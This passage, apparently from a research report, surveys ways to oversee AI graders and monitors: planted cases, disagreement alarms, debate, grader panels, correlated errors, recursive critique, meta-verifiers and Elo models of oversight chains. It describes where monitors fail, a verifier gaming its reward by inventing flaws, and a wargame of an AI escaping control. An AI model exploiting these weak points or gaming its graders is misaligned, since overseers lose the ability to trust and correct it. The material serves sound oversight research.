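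Robinson might still find a shortcut that the planted days don't expose. Rahman argues that if a shortcut leads to the same reports with the same probabilities, whatever Friday does, it detects shirking as well as real checking does, so nobody needs to prevent it. The same argument applies to any further shortcut that replaces the first, and because the number of possible actions is finite, the series has to end.

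The owner could also try to avoid paying by lying about the secret instructions. Rahman describes a version with two workers in which Robinson and the workers pay one another, so the owner spends nothing and has no reason to lie.

The contract has two practical weaknesses. If the owner plants shirking on 1% of days, Robinson's payment for catching it must be at least 100 times the effort of a check, and it grows without limit as the planted days become rarer. The contract also fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) find that randomising a monitor's incentives can help when a criminal can bribe the monitor, though this depends on what private information each side already has.

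### Planting cases for a grader

Rahman lists many real uses of planted cases. American airport security puts images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they hand in the full amount. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into the work of people who rate images.

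An operator can plant known bad actions among those a grader reads. A human grader may read more carefully because any case could be a test. A fixed model does not change in response, so the planted cases only measure its miss rate. A model in training can learn from them, and then the size of the rewards matters.

Suppose a developer adds 1,000 planted bad actions to the running example of a million actions, 100 of them bad. If each correct verdict earns one point, a grader that approves everything earns 99.9% of the points. Under Rahman's payments, the same grader earns only half the maximum.

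The developer must also decide how to treat flags on actions that nobody planted. Rahman's owner can assume that Friday worked on the other days, because the contract gives Friday a reason to obey. A developer who assumes that every unplanted action is acceptable will be wrong about the 100 real bad ones. A grader with a 10% miss rate would flag 90 of them, and training would penalise it for those correct flags. A person should therefore check flags on unplanted actions before they count as errors, or the developer should leave them out of the training.

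Planted cases must look ordinary to the grader. If an operator follows Rahman's example closely and instructs the agent to attempt something forbidden, the agent's messages could mention the instruction and reveal the test. Codex's reviewer reads those messages, so the operator would have to remove any such mention. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they couldn't reveal the test to it.

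### What disagreement can prove without any answers

Planting cases requires someone who knows the right verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, considers what an operator can learn without them. If two graders give different verdicts on the same output, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on d of n outputs, they make at least d errors between them, so at least one has an accuracy no higher than:

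1 − d / (2n)

An operator who requires a higher accuracy from both graders then knows that at least one falls short of it. This check never gives a false alarm, provided each output has exactly one correct verdict.

The full method can set a separate requirement for each kind of verdict. It goes through every possible number of right answers of each kind and works out which scores the graders could have achieved. The alarm fires if there is no case in which all the graders could meet the requirements.

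Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates this with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 and the benchmark's researchers each chose the better of two answers or called a tie. They disagreed on nine, so one of them must have made at least five errors and been at most 80% accurate.

The paper goes further and claims that one of the two graders must have below 50% accuracy on some kind of verdict, but its own counts contradict this. If the researchers' verdicts were all correct, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of the 4 comparisons that the first answer won, 10 of the 18 that the second won, and all 3 ties. Both graders would be above 50% on every kind of verdict, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off.

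A majority vote of other human experts gives a rough measure of the errors that disagreement between two evaluators doesn't reveal. Judged by that vote, GPT-4 was right on 14 of the 25 comparisons and the researchers on 15. Together they made 21 errors, but their disagreements prove only nine. They must have agreed on at least two wrong verdicts, which comparing their answers could not reveal.

The alarm doesn't show which grader is at fault. An operator can add an answer key as another grader, but if the alarm then fires, the key itself may be wrong.

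The method is also weak where misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one grader catches all 100 bad actions in a million, another misses every one, and neither raises a false alarm. They disagree on 0.01% of actions, which proves only that at least one of them has an accuracy of 99.995% or less. An operator would have to require accuracy above 99.995% to notice a grader that catches nothing.

### Debate

When two graders disagree, the operator still has to find out which is right. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and could not answer the question alone.

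Suppose two debaters are arguing over whether a program of a million lines ever sends a password to an outside server. One claims that it doesn't, divides the program into ten parts and makes a claim about each. The other picks a part whose claim it thinks is false. The first debater divides that part into ten, and so on. After six rounds a single line remains, and the judge reads only that line. If the original claim was false, at least one of the ten smaller claims must also be false, so an honest opponent always has a false claim to pick.

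In theory, debate lets a judge settle harder questions. A judge who hears one side and can do only a limited amount of checking can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions like which player can force a win in certain board games. A winning strategy may have no short proof, because it has to answer every possible reply, but a debate needs to follow only one line of play.

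The claim assumes that the judge is right about the final step and that the honest debater can find the false part. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into so many plausible parts that finding the false one takes more computation than the honest debater has.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate to reduce this problem. One debater divides the claim into parts, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as the result does not depend on very small changes in those estimates. The proof covers idealised debaters and does not establish whether real arguments are stable enough to meet this condition.

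The experimental results are mixed. Engels and colleagues, whose work on capability steps was discussed earlier, compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger model. They measured general ability on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They estimated that against a model with that lead, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and less than 15% of the time in each of the other contests.

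Debate still needs a trusted judge, but the judge only has to check one small step. It also depends on the debaters having different blind spots. If the second debater misses the same flaw as the first, the judge never sees the line that contains it.

### Panels and graders of graders

A simpler arrangement is to combine the verdicts of several graders. Silva and colleagues describe three ways to do this when models judge other models' verdicts: a weighted average, a majority vote, and a discussion in which the models take different roles.

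One method with encouraging results has several models score each verdict and discards those below a threshold. It reportedly raised precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a test set for graders. But precision counts only the verdicts the method keeps, so it doesn't measure how many good ones were discarded.

The method mentioned earlier, which trains a model on comparisons of its own gradings, raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. A model also grades the answers on AlpacaEval 2, so some of that gain may reflect preferences the two models share. In a third study, meta-judges were about as biased as single graders, though they were modestly less prone to favour answers in a certain position. Silva and colleagues consider meta-judging promising but list shared model biases among its unsolved problems.

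Comparing graders' scores can also show when a person should step in. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes this for monitoring whether AI systems comply with regulations. Several models score each output on criteria such as data protection. The system accepts the scores if they are close and calls in a person if the spread reaches a set threshold, because the disagreement may mean the rule itself is unclear.

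Dussert leaves this trigger for later testing but does test the graders, four small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on 49 annotated cases. Their agreement with the annotations ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, and changing the order of the questions lowered it by up to 25 percentage points. Graders this unreliable could disagree often for reasons unrelated to an unclear rule. The more serious risk is that they agree on a wrong verdict, since nobody would then be called.

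### How often graders make the same mistakes

If two graders each have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, the chance that both are wrong is:

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

If two graders each err 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong 4.8% of the time, so when one errs, the other also errs in about 60% of cases.

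Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of similarity across many models. They start with how often two models are both right or both wrong, and subtract the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement and score 0.5. The researchers' own measure also accounts for whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

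Nine models then graded the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

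Some of the 0.84 correlation arises because more accurate models also resemble good graders more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. Using a different model as the grader therefore does not remove favouritism if the two models are similar.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. This is worrying for oversight because people rely more on model graders as models improve. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and does not establish the cause.

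In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found strong overlap in the errors of much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

Researchers often convert such a correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent graders would provide as much statistical information as the panel. For k graders it is:

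effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The table compares Kohli's panel with three panels that Hossain and colleagues tested on 400 pairs of responses.

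| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Average grader's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.8 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models and the five open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

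More effective votes do not guarantee better verdicts. The three strongest models had the fewest effective votes but the highest accuracy. The small open models had nearly three times as many and did worst, partly because the researchers counted their tied votes as wrong. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% accuracy against 68.0% for the three strongest models.

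The majority vote of Kohli's nine graders was right 72% of the time on one task, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. The panel barely beat its best member, which scored 71.8%, and on two other tasks the best member beat the panel. A panel can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shopping, 21 grader configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each configuration alone.

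Kohli's results also suggest how a disagreement trigger like Dussert's might perform. The nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Across all 1,000 items, the majority was wrong on 280. A person who reviewed every item on which the models disagreed would read 681 items and see 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 68%. The trigger helps, but it requires a lot of reading and misses the 29 unanimous errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so unanimous verdicts may be more common in ordinary use.

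The usual advice is to choose graders from different companies, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Among frontier models, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between Google's Gemini models (0.40) as between models from different companies (0.42). Pairing a frontier model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate.

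Even the average correlation can mislead, because it can fall while the majority's verdicts become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues found that this could happen when they concentrated errors in a few members of a panel. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method. On eight further datasets, this procedure led to a simple majority vote every time. The trusted examples are still necessary, because graders' verdicts alone don't show whether the graders agree on the truth or share a mistake.

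## How many levels of checking are worth having

A third answer to the regress is that an operator can stop after a few levels, even though nothing checks the last one. This makes sense if each level has an easier job than the one below it, so that errors shrink from one level to the next, or if another level would find too few new mistakes to justify its cost.

The idea of using a chain of evaluators to extend a small amount of human judgement dates back to at least 2018, when Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. In this method, a developer trains a model to predict human preferences and uses its feedback to train other models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes increasingly capable reward models then helping to train increasingly powerful systems. The chain ultimately depends on human judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to say whether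 this approach suits deployed agents better than debate or than grading each step of a model's reasoning.

### Judging other judgements

People usually find it easier to check an answer than to produce one. Recursive critique applies this idea repeatedly. One person answers a question, another criticises the answer, and a third criticises the critique. If each job is easier than the one before, people could oversee work that they could neither do nor check directly.

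An experiment published in 2025 tested this with people in every role. On mathematics questions, people who answered directly got the right answer 66% of the time. Those who criticised other people's answers got it 83% of the time, and those who criticised the critiques got it 91% of the time.

A critic sees earlier attempts at the question, so some of this gain could come from combining them. The researchers therefore compared the critics with a majority vote among several answers from one stage and with a tally of the earlier verdicts. Voting alone is unlikely to explain a rise to 91%. If three people are each right 66% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make independent errors, their majority is right 73% of the time, and a majority of five is right 78% of the time. A vote can do better on multiple-choice questions, where the wrong votes are split among several options.

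In a second experiment, people judged the work of Qwen2.5 models, which answered each question, criticised the answers and then criticised the critiques. The table shows the results for TEM4, a Chinese exam for university students of English.

| | With the 7B model | With the 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Person answers alone | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| AI answers | 52.3% | 65.6% |
| Person criticises the AI's answers | 59.4% | 67.2% |
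| Person criticises the AI's critiques | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Person criticises the AI's critiques of critiques | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who could answer only a third of the questions did better than the AI once they could see its answers. But with the larger model, their lead at the first critique was only 67.2% to 65.6%. The percentages fit 64 human answers at each stage, so that lead is one answer, and each human figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

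The top level also didn't help reliably. It lowered accuracy with the smaller model and raised it with the larger one, except on mathematics, where accuracy with the larger model fell from 70.3% to 65.6%. The higher levels saved time, though. With the larger model, people took about 22 minutes to answer an English question set and 15 minutes to criticise the AI's critiques.

When models filled every role, most of the benefit disappeared. Critiques at all three levels brought little or no improvement over the accuracy of the first answers. A separate analysis covered harder questions, which a model had answered correctly in one to six of ten attempts. On the mathematics questions in this group, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.1% with one level of critique, 26.9% with two and 27.3% with three. Even the first gain may be partly an illusion, because choosing questions on which the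 first answers did badly makes any new attempt look better.

A critic rarely recovers the right answer when both answers it receives are wrong. Qwen2.5-14B ended up with the right answer 55.5% of the time when it received one right and one wrong, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. In the latter case, the next two levels recovered the right answer 1.6% and 1.3% of the time. A model can't find a fact it lacks by criticising itself, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that self-correction deteriorates when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it criticises.

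### A trained second level

Those models had no special training as critics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a second level of checking to help grade mathematical proofs. Their grader, called a verifier, lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 1 if complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if fundamentally wrong. At first, training rewarded the verifier for matching mathematicians' scores, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws.

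To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* on those scores. It judges whether the flaws in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became:

reward = correct format × closeness to the experts' score × quality of the analysis

Because the terms multiply, an invented flaw can cancel the reward for a correct score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so part of the gain may come from analyses that score higher without being better. The second level of checking improved the analyses, while the verifier's accuracy in scoring proofs stayed the same. Better analyses help when a model has to repair its proof, but an operator who only wants to block or allow an action would gain nothing from them.

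Shao and colleagues then used both levels to label new proofs without people:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. When an analysis reports a flaw, several meta-verifications review it. The analysis counts only if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof receives full marks. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

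This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement. They also argue that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is the claim behind recursive critique. However, the second level reads only the analyses that report a flaw, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch a flaw that every analysis missed.

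The researchers reduce such misses by repeating the first level. In their most demanding tests, the system stopped revising a proof once the proof had passed 64 analyses. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of finding a given flaw, the proof would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time, but a proof with a flaw that no analysis could recognise would pass every time. The competition results suggest that such flaws were uncommon. Experts confirmed the system's complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and on problems it didn't fully solve, the system typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

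Whether the second level has an easier job than the first depends on what it receives. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives its meta-verifier an expert's account of the real errors and tells it not to grade the proof again. The meta-verifier only has to match the grader's complaints with the known errors, but an expert must first read every proof. *ScalePRM* (2025) has no such account, and tells its second-level model to consider how it would verify each step without referring to the original verification. Checking independently could reveal an error that the first grader's explanation makes look reasonable, but it also makes the second job about as hard as the first and open to the same mistakes.

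### Why extra checks stop paying

A simple model shows how quickly the returns fall. Suppose an operator flags an output if any of n checks flags it. A share s of the bad outputs defeats every check, perhaps because all the checks lack the same fact. Each check misses a share m of the other bad outputs, independently of the rest. The overall miss rate is then:

miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m^n

The formula also applies to levels if each new level rereads everything the levels below have passed and can overturn the verdict. The table uses the running example of a million actions, 100 of them bad, with s at 5%, m at 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1% for each check. False alarms are independent too, so n checks have a combined false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.99^n.

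| Checks | Miss rate | False flags | Extra false flags for each extra bad action caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 9,999 | 130 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 19,898 | 650 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 29,698 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 39,400 | 16,000 |

The second check catches about 15 more bad actions, the third catches three more, and the fourth will probably catch one or none. Each adds nearly 10,000 false alarms. An operator who would accept 1,000 false alarms to stop one more bad action should use two checks, and one who would accept 10,000 should use three. If the checks tend to raise the same false alarms, the total number of false alarms grows more slowly, but the miss rate still can't fall below 5%.

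Only a different kind of check can lower that limit. Suppose the operator adds a third check that misses 40% of bad actions, twice as many as m, but whose misses are independent of those of the first two. It catches 60% of the bad actions that both of them missed, so the miss rate falls from 8.8% to 3.5%, lower than any number of the original checks could achieve. Running a command in an isolated copy of the workspace, as Wu and colleagues did, could provide such a check, because it gives the grader facts it could not get by rereading.

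An operator can estimate s by running two similar checks on planted bad outputs. Let c1 be the share that one check catches on average, and c2 the share that at least one of the two catches. Then:

m = c2 / c1 − 1

s = 1 − c1 / (1 − m)

If one check catches 76% and two catch 91.2%, then s, the share that every check misses, is 5%, and m, the share of the rest that each check misses, is 20%. For two graders that each err 8% of the time, with the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found, the same calculation gives an s of about 4.6%. A second grader would reduce the share of cases that every grader gets wrong from 8% to 4.8%, and a third would reduce it by only another 0.1 percentage points.

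These estimates need many planted cases. With 100, the measured value of c1 could easily be wrong by eight percentage points, more than the 5% the operator is trying to measure. Real cases also don't divide neatly into impossible and ordinary ones. If some are difficult but not impossible for every check, the miss rate will keep falling slowly after the point where the formula predicts it will level off.

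### Levels that check only a sample

Many second-level checks use a sample of verdicts only to measure the grader's accuracy, and don't overturn any of them. False alarms then do little harm, but each extra level makes the measurement less certain. Suppose a grader agrees with a second-level model on 90% of cases, the second-level model agrees with a panel of people on 95%, and the panel is wrong on at most 1%. The second-level model could then be wrong on up to 6% of cases, so the grader's accuracy is somewhere between 84% and 96%.

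If the panel judged the grader's cases directly and agreed with 90% of its verdicts, the range would be 89% to 91%, apart from sampling error. The middle level made the result less certain. It is worth having only when it can read many more cases than the panel could, or when the operator needs to search for rare mistakes. For an occasional test on a few hundred cases, the operator should leave it out.

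*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a proof that no finite chain of supervisors can certify that a generally capable AI system will always keep a required property. The proof assumes that each supervisor must itself be such a system, so no algorithm can establish that it will always work correctly, and adding another supervisor above it raises the same problem. Even if the proof is sound, it concerns guarantees rather than error rates. An operator choosing between two checks and three needs to know whether the third lowers the miss rate from 8.8% to 5.8%, and can measure that without a guarantee.

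### How many capability steps

The calculation is different for capability steps, in which each model oversees a stronger one. Another check on the same output can only lower the miss rate, but each added capability step is another point where oversight can fail.

Engels and colleagues rate each model's skill as an overseer and its skill at defeating oversight. If the opponent's rating exceeds the overseer's by D points, the standard Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of winning:

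p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances that each step succeeds. The best number of steps depends on two gaps. The *general gap* is the difference in overall ability between the first overseer and the final model. The *domain gap* is the final model's rating at defeating oversight minus the first overseer's rating at overseeing.

Suppose the general gap is 500 points and the domain gap 300, and both skills rise by one point for each point of general ability. A model with the same general ability as its overseer would then be 200 points behind in the contest. Dividing the general gap into n equal steps gives the opponent this lead at every step:

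D = 300 − 500 + 500/n

| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Two steps are best, but they barely improve on one. An overseer with a 200-point advantage still loses 24% of the time, and making the steps smaller can't reduce the failure rate of any step below that, so a long chain almost always fails somewhere.

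Making the contest easier for the overseer helps far more than changing the number of steps. If the domain gap were −300 instead of 300, a single step would succeed 85% of the time and three steps together 93%.

When the contest favours the overseer very strongly and both skills rise at the rate in this example, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps approaches:

general gap × ln(10) / 400

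The best number of steps is about one for every 174 points. Failures are then so rare that the chance of failing somewhere is roughly the number of steps times the chance of failing at each one. Beyond that number, the harm from adding another contest outweighs the benefit of making every contest easier. For a gap of 500 points, the formula gives 2.9 steps, close to the three in the easier example. One step is best when the contest strongly favours the opponent, and also when the two gaps are equal, since every step then succeeds less than half the time.

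Engels and colleagues applied this theory to four games between language models. The table shows their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five players, identify one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a malicious change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
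| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

In debate, a judge who chose a side at random would win half the time, so the 51.7% is little better than guessing. Random players would almost never win the other games.

More encouragingly for debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading a given judge. In backdoor code, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did. More capable attackers were more likely to produce a malicious change that worked, although the working changes were no harder to detect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a similarly mixed earlier finding that larger models are better critics but produce outputs that are harder to criticise.

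None of this is an estimate for a real chain of AI systems. Engels and colleagues measured single contests and calculated the results for chains from them. The models were following instructions to deceive, and many of the malicious changes would have been obvious to a person. In the wargame, another model decided whether the AI had escaped, so a convincing story about escaping counted as success.

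How the steps depend on each other could matter more than how many there are. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 43% of the time, so the chain succeeds 18% of the time if the steps are independent. The chain would succeed 43% of the time if the second step succeeded whenever the first did, and would never succeed if the second step failed whenever the first succeeded.

A developer may also have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes for the chance that every repetition has succeeded to fall to one half. For a chain with a 93% chance of success each time, that takes about nine repetitions.

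### Accepting feedback at every level

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a different response to the regress, which was to accept that there is no final level and build a system that people can correct at any level.

Demski's main example is language. Nobody can write down all the rules of English, and both grammar books and native speakers make mistakes. People still learn to use it well, and often notice an error after making it. They can correct a sentence, a rule about sentences, or a way of choosing between rules. Demski thinks learning what people want from an AI system is similar, because no single source of feedback is completely reliable.

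He argues that developers keep moving this problem up a level. If they can't write down what to reward, they train a system to learn it from people. They then have to specify how the system should learn, and if they can't do that either, they can train it to learn how to learn. Each move helps somewhat but leaves a new top level that nobody has specified correctly.

Demski's later defence of the proposal, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, explains why a separate overseer at the top would not be enough. Suppose people label some of a system's lines of reasoning as harmful, and an upper level learns to recognise similar ones. The upper level's own reasoning could be just as harmful, and people have no way to give feedback on it. He therefore wants a single system that accepts feedback on all its reasoning, including its reasoning about feedback.

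People can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, so lessons from one level must carry over to others. A grader that learns not to trust confident claims without evidence could apply that lesson to an agent's explanation, to another grader's verdict and to its own methods. Shao and colleagues did a small version of this when they trained one model to grade both proofs and analyses of proofs. But experts supplied labels for both tasks, and Demski's system could not rely on having such labels at higher levels.

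Demski's sketch of such a system uses a *quantilizer*, a procedure that allows for errors in its own scores. It draws options from a source that people believe to be safe, then chooses at random from, say, the top-scoring 10% rather than taking the option with the highest score. In the proposal, other quantilizers choose the scoring rule, the safe source and the percentage, and further quantilizers choose the settings for those.

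Nobody could run infinitely many levels, so Demski looks for a mix of settings that reproduces itself, meaning that a quantilizer run with settings drawn from the mix produces new settings in the same proportions. Adding another level then changes nothing, so the system can stop.

Demski identifies serious problems with this design. Many mixes reproduce themselves, including useless and dangerous ones, so people would have to choose a starting point that leads to a good one. Finding even one would take an enormous amount of computation. Harmful settings at the start could also select successors that look harmless but contain subtle faults. The original settings would then be absent from the final mix, so feedback could no longer act on them. He considers the fixed rule for turning feedback into changes the most significant problem, because it prevents the system from getting better at interpreting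 what people mean.

Other researchers doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels, since they often overlook in the abstract what would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski replied that the system should work out what people would say if they could keep more levels in mind. He acknowledged that this was risky, because the simplest way to extend human judgement to higher levels is to copy its mistakes.

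Another objection was that an early mistake could become permanent if early feedback determines how the system reads later feedback. But if the order of the feedback makes no difference, the system apparently can't improve its reading over time. Demski's answer is to keep all the feedback in one pool and restart training after each addition. The system first reads everything in a simple way, then uses what it has learned to read everything again. He concedes that this would be impractical and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

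The proposal remains theoretical. The system's trust in a way of reasoning would depend partly on that same reasoning, and Demski says it is "quite unclear" how such a system should update its beliefs.

Demski's disagreement with those who would stop early depends largely on what the grader has to judge. If it has to judge whether a command deletes a database, the operator can plant cases with known answers. A mistake at any level that affects the verdicts will then show up as a wrong answer, so two or three levels may be enough. Demski is concerned with goals for which nobody has an answer key. A system that misunderstood feedback about those goals could misread every later correction in the same way, and adding a grader with the same misunderstanding would not reveal it.
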